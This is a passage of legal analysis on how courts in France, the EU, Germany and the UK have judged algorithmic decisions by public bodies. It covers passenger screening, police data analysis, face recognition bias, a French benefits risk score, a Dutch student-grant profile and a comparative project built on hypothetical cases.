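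### French decisions by algorithm alone

In 2018 the French parliament used the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by statute to let administrations make more kinds of decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would give up their rule-making power to algorithms that define their own rules.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the provision because it let software apply only rules and criteria that the administration, as controller, had defined in advance. The judges also relied on conditions in the statute. The decision letter must mention the algorithm, and the administration must explain its main features on request. Anyone who appeals to the administration is entitled to an answer that does not rest on the algorithm alone. The administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that processes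 sensitive data, or on one whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret.

The statute also requires the controller to master the software and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. The judges therefore concluded that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

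Suppose a city assigns nursery places by points, and its software adjusts the points every night to reduce the number of offers that parents decline. The software finds that families who live far away decline more often, so it deducts 8 points from their scores. No official wrote that rule, and a family refused a place on Tuesday may get an explanation on Friday that describes different points from those used in the decision. The city could keep the software if it only proposed new points. An official would compare them with the old ones, test them on past applications, approve them and store each version with its date.

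Controlling the system requires more than approving its changes. An official who accepts every proposal because fewer offers were declined has validated the changes, but could not tell the family why distance counts against them. The judges did not say how thorough the check must be, and approval easily became routine in the Polish job centres. The rule also covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm, so a city could avoid it by having an official make the final choice, even if only on paper.

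### How the EU screens air passengers

The EU Court considered learning software in a case about airline passenger data. Under a 2016 directive, airlines must send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. These passenger name records (PNR) include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court.

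The unit receives the records 48 to 24 hours before departure, and its software searches for each passenger in databases, such as those of wanted people. It also compares each booking with preset criteria that describe how offenders tend to travel, to find people the police do not yet know. The European Commission (2020) gives as examples a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. An officer must review every match by hand before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

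In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU called the system set up by the EU's passenger name record directive a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. The directive allows passenger information units to search "relevant databases", which could have meant any database that the intelligence services hold. The Court limited this to databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert, because wider searches could produce a detailed profile of someone who had merely booked a flight. It also limited the system to terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.

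### Why most matches are wrong

The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were incorrect matches. The EDPB (2021), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, had already applied the Commission's 2019 rates to a year's air traffic, estimated at 924 million passengers. The software would flag 0.59% of them, or 5,451,600 people. Officers would reject 4,435,200 of these matches and pass on 1,016,400, or 0.11% of all passengers.

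By these rates about 81% of the matches were wrong, slightly less than the Court's five out of six. The totals are rough, since the 924 million may include flights for which airlines sent no data. The million people passed on were not necessarily criminals, because the unit had only found that their matches deserved further examination. The EDPB attributed part of the problem to airlines' data, which often lack a date of birth. A traveller who shares a name with a wanted person may therefore produce a match that the officer cannot resolve.

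Better data would not eliminate false matches, because offenders are rare among passengers. Suppose 100 million people fly, 1,000 of them are traffickers, and the software catches 900 of the traffickers. The number of innocent people it flags then depends almost entirely on its error rate for ordinary passengers.

| Mistakes about innocent passengers | Innocent people flagged | Traffickers flagged | Share of flagged people who are traffickers |
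|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 500,000 | 900 | 1 in 557 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 | 900 | 1 in 57 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 | 900 | about 1 in 7 |

Nearly everyone the program flags is innocent, even though it is right about 99.5% of innocent people. Statisticians call the share of traffickers among all passengers the base rate, and neglecting it is a common mistake. Catching the remaining 100 traffickers would hardly help, since it would only improve the first row from 1 in 557 to 1 in 501. A judge who hears that a system is "99.5% accurate" should therefore ask how many people it checked and how many of them were likely to be offenders.

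The CJEU accepted that false matches limit the system's usefulness but found it suitable because it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), by the campaign group EDRi, objects that an error rate of five in six should have led to the opposite conclusion. The Court's test is lenient, since a measure counts as suitable if it contributes to its aim at all. The evidence that the system did so was also thin. The Commission had offered thirteen case studies without details, and the EDPB pointed out that one of them concerned a fugitive whom an ordinary border check would have caught.

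The Court held that the system's suitability depends essentially on the officers who review the matches. At five minutes each, reviewing the 5.4 million matches would take about 450,000 hours a year, or nearly 300 full-time staff across the EU. That is affordable, but the officers also need a basis for their checks, so the Court required units to give them objective review criteria and to document each review. Officers may pass on a match only if it supports a reasonable suspicion, and must drop it if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. The authorities that receive it may not take a decision that harms the passenger based only on the automated match.

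### Why the criteria must be fixed in advance

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this word rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review".

Units must still update their criteria regularly, partly to reduce false matches. The criteria must be targeted, proportionate and specific, and must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against them. They may not use traits such as ethnic origin or religion, and even neutrally worded criteria may not put people with those traits at a particular disadvantage. The German government suggested at the hearing that units could look instead at how people prepare and make their journeys, and the Court agreed.

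The judges also gave a reason that does not depend on the word "pre-determined". Because such technology is opaque, nobody may be able to tell why a program picked out a particular passenger. The officer's review would then be pointless, and the passenger could lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

A hypothetical passenger, Inês, misses her connection because border police question her for three hours. If the unit used preset criteria, its records show that she matched on three points: her travel agency, a detour through a particular city and a single small bag. She can reply that no other agency in her district sells cheap tickets to her parents' country, and that most of its customers share her origin. A judge can ask the unit how many of the agency's customers it has flagged and how many of them had done anything wrong. If a program has rewritten the criteria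 since her flight, the record may contain only a score. Inês would then not know what to dispute, the officer could not have checked the match properly, and the judge would have nothing to check against the ban on discrimination.

During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not show Inês the criteria, but she must be able to understand how they work so that she can decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. Inês must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. This goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the EU Court did not specify the claimant's rights when only the judge sees the material.

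None of this helps a passenger who never learns that the software flagged her. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, the Court also seems to require authorities to notify people of positive matches. The judgment does not expressly state such a duty.

The same commentary notes that the Court cut the storage period for ordinary passengers' records from five years to six months. Units therefore have less data from which analysts or programs can derive criteria, and the Commission had described historical records as necessary for testing new criteria.

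### What the Hessian police software did

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the US company Palantir so that its police could search their own records, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Its parliament gave the practice a legal basis in 2018, and Hamburg passed an almost identical provision in 2019. Legislators in Hesse pointed to the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed how badly information flowed between police systems.

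According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform drew automatically on three databases, which held records on criminal investigations, on preventing future crimes and on everyday police cases. The last also covered witnesses, people who had reported something, and people involved in traffic accidents. The platform could also use data from seized phones and from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a particular mast and yield around 100,000 pieces of data each. When the judges asked about uninvolved people, the ministry answered that nobody in the case records was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

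About 2,099 people had access to the platform, and they used it in some 14,000 cases a year. They were responding to a danger in 2,000 of these cases and trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger existed in the other 12,000. The Court reviewed only the power to use the platform for this second purpose. Hamburg had never used its own version of that power.

The complainants included opponents of each law, supported by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings test cases. They did not have to show that the police had searched for them. As in the SyRI case, the judges assessed what the legislation allowed rather than what the authorities said they did. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not want intelligent algorithms, but the judges found no significant difference between the two terms.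 The German research institute for digital transformation, bidt, notes that the Court therefore set its standards as if the police were using artificial intelligence, although Hesse was not.

### Data, method and threshold

Automated analysis of stored data interferes with the right to informational self-determination, a person's right under the German constitution to control the use of their data. The Federal Constitutional Court held that such analysis can be lawful, under conditions that depend on how deeply it intrudes. Parliament can reduce the intrusion by limiting the data, for instance by excluding witnesses, biometric data or records from telephone surveillance. It can also limit the method. Looking up a name in several databases intrudes less than searching for statistical patterns without a particular suspect, and a machine's assessment of how dangerous someone is intrudes most.

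The deeper the intrusion, the more the police must know before they start, and the more important the interest they protect must be.

| How deeply the analysis intrudes | What the police must be protecting | What they must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously, for example by building personality profiles | particularly weighty interests, such as life or liberty | facts that point to an identifiable danger |
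| Less seriously | interests of considerable weight | facts that point to an identifiable danger |
| Less seriously | particularly weighty interests | less than an identifiable danger |
| No deeper than officers could go by hand, only faster | whatever the rules on reusing the data allow | some reason for the search |

An identifiable danger must be based on specific facts, not general experience alone. The facts must show what kind of incident could happen within a foreseeable time and point to specific people whose identity the police know well enough to direct the measure at them.

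This threshold also reduces the share of matches that are false. Suppose police know of a planned attack and have the names of 200 people around the suspects, 10 of whom are involved. A program with the same error rates as in the first row of the passenger example would flag 9 of the 10 and about one of the other 190. Nine out of ten flagged people would be correct matches, compared with one in 557 at the airport. The judges did not argue from statistics, but they had a similar concern, that police would target people who had given no cause for suspicion.

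The provisions in Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limits on data or methods, so they had to meet the strictest conditions, which they did not. The judges declared Hamburg's power void. Hesse could keep using its power until 30 September 2023 under narrow conditions, including a written explanation for each search. The power to analyse data in response to a danger remained in force because the complainants had not challenged it adequately.

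The judges were more permissive about learning software than the EU Court. Self-learning systems can refine the profiles that police officers use or create new ones. They may increasingly depart from their human programming, so that nobody can check the results. The judges cited the passage on opacity from the passenger ruling but did not infer a general ban from it. Police may use such systems if special procedural safeguards compensate for the reduced scrutiny. However, if parliament wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute itself must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

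The Court did not decide what the special safeguards must be, because the complaints on that point were inadmissible. It observed that people rarely learn of such searches, so administrative courts seldom review them. The police must therefore publish their general criteria where a statute leaves details to them, and document how they use those criteria so that data protection officers can check. This protects the public, but a person the software has wrongly linked to a crime still does not know she has something to contest.

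### New police laws since the ruling

The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, soon reminded legislators of these limits in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). The title translates as "Observe constitutional requirements in automated data analysis by police and intelligence services!"

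The ruling did not stop automated analysis. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation in response to it. He counts the ruling among almost three dozen in which the Court ordered corrections to a surveillance power instead of rejecting it outright. Parliaments can use such judgments as instructions for drafting new legislation.

Critics doubt that legislators have followed the judges' requirements. The judges had explained in detail how to make an analysis less intrusive, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of this guidance, especially when choosing which data to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone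 runs a search. He considers the new powers unconstitutional because they come with no time limits for this storage and no conditions for including a person.

Police in several states already use such software, and federal bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, ensure human control and give people effective legal protection. The Court did not have to decide most of these issues in 2023. Pfeffer (2026) adds in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the tools will usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that the constitutional limits on AI in policing are still mostly unsettled.

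The GFF has two more constitutional complaints pending, against the rules in Bavaria and the new rules in Hesse. In deciding them, the Court could say what safeguards a learning system needs.

### Learned models and models that keep learning

Developers can freeze a learned model before launch or let it keep adjusting itself while officials use it. All three courts clearly objected to unsupervised change during use. Whether they also restricted frozen models is disputed, mainly in the debate about the EU ruling.

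Verfassungsblog (2023) presents the ruling as prohibiting machine learning systems that can change their own assessments without human intervention or review, which a frozen model cannot do. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who was then a Member of the European Parliament, took the ruling to mean that no black-box machine learning may assign risk values to passengers. That would also exclude a frozen model if nobody can explain its results.

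The wording favours the narrow reading, since "pre-determined" means fixed beforehand, as a frozen model is. The directive also provides for units to develop criteria from past records, and it would be odd if an analyst could look for patterns in those records by hand but not with a statistical program. Eighteen months later, in *Schufa*, the EU Court allowed statutes to authorise automated decisions that use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, which it could hardly have done if the Charter prohibited every formula whose weights come from data.

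The Court's reasoning supports Breyer's reading. The judges feared that officers, passengers and courts would be unable to find out why the software had produced a match. Freezing a complex model does not solve this, because a unit can run Inês's booking through it again and get the same score, but still not know whether her travel agency or her parents' country made the difference. Counterfactual tests would help, though the score may depend on combinations of details that nobody thought to test.

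The two readings differ in practice only over opaque models that developers train once and freeze, as they do with most language models. Both would allow a simple formula such as the Austrian job seekers' score, because anyone can see how much each factor counts, and both would rule out a program that rewrites its weights every night without review, however simple its formula. The narrow reading of the ban is probably correct for a frozen but opaque model, but using such a model to screen passengers could still be unlawful. The unit would have to show that its criteria are specific and do not disadvantage a protected group even indirectly, give its officers a way to verify each match, and let a judge examine how the program works. A unit that cannot explain its model would fail these requirements whether or not the model counts as self-learning.

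The French decision supports a similar distinction. Its ban mentions only algorithms that revise their own rules, but the duty to explain a decision in detail applies to any software that decides alone. In its ruling on the law for the Paris Olympics, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) accepted a trial of software that looks for preset events in camera footage, such as an abandoned bag. The law expressly provided for software trained on data. The judges accepted the trial partly because people would keep permanent control over the software's development, use and any changes. The software only alerted an operator and made no decisions about people, so the case does not show that a frozen model could satisfy the duty to explain.

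German law does not clearly classify frozen models, which learn from data but do not change during use. The Federal Constitutional Court contrasted self-learning systems with software that cannot evolve independently and is "rigidly programmed". A frozen neural network cannot evolve independently, but nobody programmed its criteria. Much of the judgment applies however such a model is classified, because the judges warned that even rigid software can be too complex to check and required a protective legal framework for any complex matching. The classification matters where police want to search before there is an identifiable danger, since the statute must then exclude self-learning systems. A legislator who excluded only software that changes during use would be taking a risk, because the Court objected that nobody could find and correct the errors, and a frozen model repeats its errors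 until somebody corrects them.

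## Discrimination: police face recognition in Wales and benefit checks in France

A judge can examine software criteria that a public body fixes in advance, but those criteria may still be unfair to a group they never mention. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against a police force that had never checked its face recognition software for bias. France's Council of State (Conseil d'État) has a similar complaint before it about the score that selects families for benefit checks. Some of the evidence in that case comes from the benefits agency itself.

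### How a neutral rule disadvantages a group

Suppose a town pays housing benefit to 1,000 households, 200 of them headed by single mothers, and can check only some of them. It chooses which to check with software that has no data on sex or family type. The software selects every household whose income changed at least three times in the past year, because people often forget to report such changes. Many of the single mothers work irregular shifts, so their incomes change often.

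| | Single mothers | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 200 | 800 |
| Selected for a check | 120 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
| Checks that find an overpayment | 60 | 80 |
| Checks that find nothing | 60 (30% of the group) | 80 (10% of the group) |

Irregular income is a proxy here, a neutral fact that often accompanies a protected trait such as sex or ethnic origin. The rule is equally accurate for both groups, since half the checks in each find an overpayment, but a single mother is three times as likely as other recipients to go through a check that finds nothing. Leaving sex out of the data does not prevent this, and it stops the town from counting how many single mothers it checks.

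Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. The Austrian employment model openly used such a trait by subtracting points for being a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU law allows direct discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin only in a few listed situations, so an office that uses such a trait can seldom defend itself by showing that its software predicts well.

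Under the EU's equality directives, the claimant must present facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The authority must then prove that it did not discriminate. In the example, a single mother could point to the selection rates of 60% and 20%. The town would answer that half of its checks in each group find an overpayment. She could reply that the town would prevent many of these errors by getting pay data directly from employers, without visiting anybody.

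Her main problem is obtaining the two rates. The EU Court eased a similar problem in *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned a Danish employer whose pay system employees could not understand. If women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. An office that uses a secret risk score could have to prove the same, but only if somebody can show a difference in results. The claimants in the SyRI case had no such figures.

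### Scanning faces in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was the claimant in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. The police had mounted cameras on vehicles and posts at public events. Software located each face in the picture, turned its features into numbers and scored its similarity to each photograph on a watchlist. If a score passed a threshold, the software alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person. The system immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match.

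Police forces can usually change the threshold. A low one produces more false alerts, and a high one misses more people on the list.

South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges was near the cameras twice. The first time, in a shopping street on 21 December 2017, the watchlists covered 919 people, including everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and the police arrested two people. The second time, at a defence exhibition in March 2018, the software correctly recognised a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Bridges was not on a watchlist either time, and he said that on the first occasion he saw no sign of the system until he was close to the police van.

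The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. On 11 August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

The first was the legal basis that Article 8 of the Convention requires. The judges found that individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One police document allowed the force to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone. Another only described where the police had tested the system so far, including music and sports events and indoor arenas.

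The second successful ground followed from the first. British data protection law requires the police to assess the risks to people's rights before they use such technology. The force assumed in its assessment that it was complying with Article 8, so it failed to address the risks created by the officers' wide discretion.

The judges rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They found that its effect on Bridges was negligible and refused to add up the equally small effects on everyone else, because it was "not a question of simple multiplication". Bridges had complained mainly about what the police had done to him, so the judges left open a different approach for challenges to a general policy. The EU Court, by contrast, reviewed the passenger screening system as a whole.

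### The duty to look for bias

The last ground concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. British authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. Parliament strengthened an earlier version of the duty after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Bridges claimed that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was.

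The High Court had found "an air of unreality" in this complaint because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such information. The duty concerns the process an authority follows, not the results, and it continues for as long as the authority uses the system. An authority that lacks relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it. The force had made an initial assessment in April 2017 but had not made another.

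The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every alert. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that checking individual alerts could not show the force whether the software was biased.

The force also relied on figures from one of its officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found 208 of them false. For women, 82% of the alerts were false, compared with 66% for men. The officer noted that some of the false alerts for women involved two women on the watchlist with very common features. About 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European, almost the same share as for correct alerts, and he concluded that there was no bias.

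His percentage means that 205 false alerts concerned white north Europeans and three concerned other people. The judges objected that he did not know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. Without those numbers, the groups' false alert rates cannot be compared.

| Other people among the 100,000 | False alerts for them | False alerts for white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.21% |
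| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.22% |

The same three alerts could come from software that is three times as likely to misidentify minorities as white people, equally likely to misidentify both, or more likely to misidentify white people. The police could not find out which, because they deleted the data of people who did not match. The judges considered this deletion an essential privacy safeguard.

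The force's remaining evidence came from the supplier, NEC. One of its managers said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose the exact composition of the training data, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without this information the police could not tell whether the software was biased.

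Without deciding which of the two was right, the judges found that the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The supplier's secrecy might be "understandable", but it did not enable the police to fulfil their own duty, which they could not delegate. The force had obtained the manager's statement only in response to the lawsuit, so secrecy was not the only reason it knew so little.

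The Italian and EU rulings on trade secrets limit what a supplier may withhold. In Wales the supplier could keep its secret, but the court held the police responsible for buying face recognition software they could not check.

An authority can also look for bias without the training data, by running the software on people whose sex and ethnic origin it knows and counting the errors. The UK's National Physical Laboratory later did this for the London and South Wales forces. In 2023 it reported no significant differences between groups at higher thresholds, but more false alerts for Black people at lower ones. The police choose the threshold, so even complete information about the training data would not have settled whether the software was biased.

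Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no ban or compensation. The force did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). The police could resume scanning once they had clearer rules and had investigated the risk of bias. The Law Gazette expected the ruling to have significant implications for other forces, and the judges hoped that every force would do what it reasonably could to rule out bias.

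Under the duty, an authority that tests its software, finds a difference and considers it seriously may still use the software, because the authority decides how much weight the difference deserves. A person who wants to stop that use would then have to prove discrimination. The duty comes from a British statute, so courts elsewhere cannot simply adopt it.

### How a French family gets a risk score

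France's national family benefits agency, CNAF, oversees the local offices that pay benefits every month to 13.8 million households, which include 32.3 million people, 13.5 million of them children. The benefits include child and housing benefits, a minimum income (RSA) and a bonus for people on low wages (*prime d'activité*). According to a translated extract from the lawsuit (Amnesty International, 2024), the agency gives each recipient a monthly score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the household is more likely to have received too much.

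The agency introduced a new version in January 2026 and published the code. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model is designed to detect overpayments of at least 600 euros that lasted at least six months. In a random sample, 18% of households had one. Like the Austrian model, it uses logistic regression. For each characteristic, the agency publishes an odds ratio, the number by which that characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. For a household with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), an odds ratio of 2.7 raises the odds to 2.7 to 9 (a 23% chance).

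There are two sets of weights. The second applies to periods after the government began filling in families' quarterly income declarations with data from employers, which it did nationwide in March 2025.

| Characteristic | Before pre-filled declarations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bonus above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
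| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sonia, an invented single mother, earns slightly less than the minimum wage, has a 20-year-old son at home and gets 800 euros a month in benefits, including a wage bonus of 260 euros. Under the newer weights, her odds are 2.6 × 1.8 × 2.1, or 9.8 times those of a household with none of these characteristics. A working couple that earns twice the minimum wage and gets less than 200 euros a month in benefits has 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32 times the odds of that same household. If the couple's modelled risk is 2%, Sonia's is about 39%.

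Inspectors receive a list of households ranked from highest to lowest score. They also consider other information and plan home visits to limit travel. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks.

### The case against the score

On 15 October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Council of State to overturn the agency's refusal to abandon the scoring. The agency had not answered their request, and its silence counted as a refusal. A later brief published by the social workers' association ANAS dates this refusal to 16 September 2024. Like the opponents of SyRI, the organisations challenged the system rather than a check on one family. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group that leads the case, reports that ten more organisations had joined by January 2026. It adds that the Défenseur des droits confirmed serious discrimination in a non-binding opinion to the court in October 2025.

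The claimants allege direct discrimination because the model raises the score for traits that French law protects. That law covers 26 grounds, including family situation and economic vulnerability, which many other equality laws omit. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, they review each published variable. They object, for example, to higher scores for families with a non-working partner, families with older children and everyone who receives RSA or the wage bonus.

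They base their claim of indirect discrimination on an October 2025 study by the agency's own statistics department. The study compared the 5% of households with the highest scores with all recipients in 2024, for both the old and the new model. According to the brief, the top group contained disproportionate numbers of single parents, especially women, and of households with children, unemployed members or incomes up to the minimum wage. Households with a member from outside the EU were also over-represented, although the new model has no data on nationality.

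### The agency's defence

The agency argues that paying each family the right amount is a legitimate aim. Most amounts depend on what families declare, and families make mistakes because the rules are complex. The agency's checks look for errors, and only 7% of the checks triggered by the score find fraud. Across all its checks, about a quarter of the money corrected goes to families who had received too little. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that the model predicts only overpayments because they are less likely to be corrected without a check. Families or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments.

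France's family benefits fund also defends its method. It says it calculated the weights from 12,000 randomly chosen files, so the data do not reflect which families inspectors used to suspect. It freezes the model for several years so that the results of its checks do not reinforce the selection. It left out sex because no benefit rule depends on it, and address because no rule explains why an address should raise the risk. It left out nationality even though some rules for foreigners differ and can cause overpayments. It also excluded earlier checks, legal disputes and how often people contact their office. It tested disability benefits but dropped them because they did not improve the prediction.

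CNAF concedes that the model uses economic circumstances but considers this unavoidable, since many benefits depend on income. It reads French law as allowing such a criterion if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. It told the court that the criteria are essential for calculating benefits and for taking account of the household. The model also selects fewer families with no income, because they have less to misreport. Random checks, or checks on the families with the highest payments, would select them more often. The agency says it has to target its checks because it has few inspectors, and that it chose a statistical method people can understand.

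The agency also denies that the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Inspectors do not see the scores themselves and can depart from the order of the list, and the agency argues that only an administrative act could count as a decision. The score accounts for less than 1% of the agency's checks. The agency told the court that the 2025 study was neither reliable nor significant.

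### How well the defence holds

The figure of less than 1% is not very informative, because 92% of the agency's 31.5 million checks are automatic corrections from data exchanges. The score prompted 46% of its on-site checks. According to committee minutes that the claimants quote, inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%. One per cent of 13.8 million households is 138,000, not far below the 166,000 checks that the score prompted. Under the *Schufa* test, this suggests that the score largely determines who faces a check, though the court would still have to decide whether a check affects people significantly enough. Minutes published by CNAF (2025) record a warning of a real risk that the score could count as an automated decision under that ruling.

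The agency has a reasonable answer to part of the direct discrimination claim. In its random sample, 26% of households with an income below 40% of the minimum wage had an overpayment of the kind the model looks for, compared with 4% of those earning at least twice the minimum wage. A family whose bonus the agency recalculates every quarter is also in a different situation from one with a stable payment. La Quadrature du Net replies that using low income to calculate a benefit, which helps the family, is different from using it to select the family for a check. That distinction is sound, but it does not show that the two kinds of family are comparable.

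The agency's position is weaker on criteria that describe the family rather than the benefit. It says a partner without work raises the score because the couple may forget to report a new job. This is a general assumption about such couples, and it was wrong for most of those in the sample, where 29% had the overpayment in question.

Outsiders can also use the published weights to test the claimants' arguments. The claimants say a variable about maintenance payments discriminates against separated parents, but the older weights multiply the odds by 1.9 whether a family declares such payments or declares none. Only families to whom the question does not apply avoid the increase. The variable covers 55% of the sample and seems to identify everyone who files quarterly declarations. It is poor evidence of bias against separated parents, but it shows how the model singles out people on income-tested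 benefits.

Necessity is harder for the agency to show. It expects pre-filled declarations to reduce errors considerably, which would help prevent overpayments without inspections. Yet it plans to move some of the staff this frees up to score-based checks. It points out that with more checks, inspectors would go further down the list, so the effects would be less concentrated on the households with the highest scores.

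The agency and the claimants also disagree about what the study proves. It covers the top 5% of scores, not the families whom inspectors checked. The claimants reply that score-based checks reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, so nearly all of them must have been in the top 5%. That makes it likely, though not certain, that the same groups are over-represented among the households checked. The agency could settle this with its own records. It has promised to monitor whom it checks by sex, nationality, age and other traits, and to measure how far the score determines inspectors' choices.

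The claimants had the study because the agency had given it to its ethics committee, on which some of them sit. Without a duty like the British one, an agency can be safer in court if it never tests its software, because it then produces no such evidence against itself.

### Which model the court must judge

The organisations challenged a refusal from September 2024, when the agency was using a model it had built in 2018 from data for 2015 to 2017. The agency published the 2026 code, but five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the disputed version. The claimants formally requested the 2018 model on 28 January 2026 and had no answer two days later. They therefore asked the court, if it rejects their main claim, to repeal the scoring from 1 January 2026 on the basis of the new model.

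They also want the Council of State to refer the case to the EU Court. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling or referral seems to have followed.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has admitted discrimination in a comparable system. Its student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile assigned a higher risk to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. It contained no data on ethnic origin, but it selected students with a migration background more often than others.

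After an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, the education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November, the government set aside 61 million euros to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students, including those who had never appealed.

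## The same hypothetical cases under different legal systems

Judgments from different countries are hard to compare because courts rule only on the disputes that people bring to them. Spain's ruling on electricity discounts and Austria's rulings on job seekers differ partly because the laws differ and partly because the programs did. A research project led from the University of Naples Federico II removed the differences between programs by asking lawyers from eleven legal systems how each system would deal with the same seven hypothetical cases of automated administrative decisions.

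### How the project worked

The method comes from private law, where Mauro Bussani and Ugo Mattei began using it in 1993. National experts all receive the same hypothetical cases, which are detailed enough that they have to consider statutes, court rulings, scholarship and the practice of officials. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes how Ferrari Zumbini's team adapted the method. The team discussed its draft with all the experts in Rome in April 2024, then replaced one case, added another and revised the rest so that each could in theory happen in every system. The experts also answered the general questions in *Questionnaire* (Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona), such as whether a statute defines automated decisions and who builds the software.

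The eleven systems are Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the EU's own administration, China and the United States. The experts finished their answers at the end of 2024, and the Italian Journal of Public Law published them in early 2026. Only the Italian and US reports were updated, in October 2025. A special issue in 2025 covered twelve more countries, including Poland, Hungary and Turkey. Ferrari Zumbini's *The Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, in that issue, compares legal frameworks and the use of AI.

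### A bonus refused by a website

In the first case a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies online for 5,000 euros in government aid for restaurants that lost income during the Covid pandemic. She fills in every field and believes she qualifies. The website shows a message that she is not eligible, gives no reason and blocks a second attempt. When she asks the office, it answers that the message amounts to a formal refusal.

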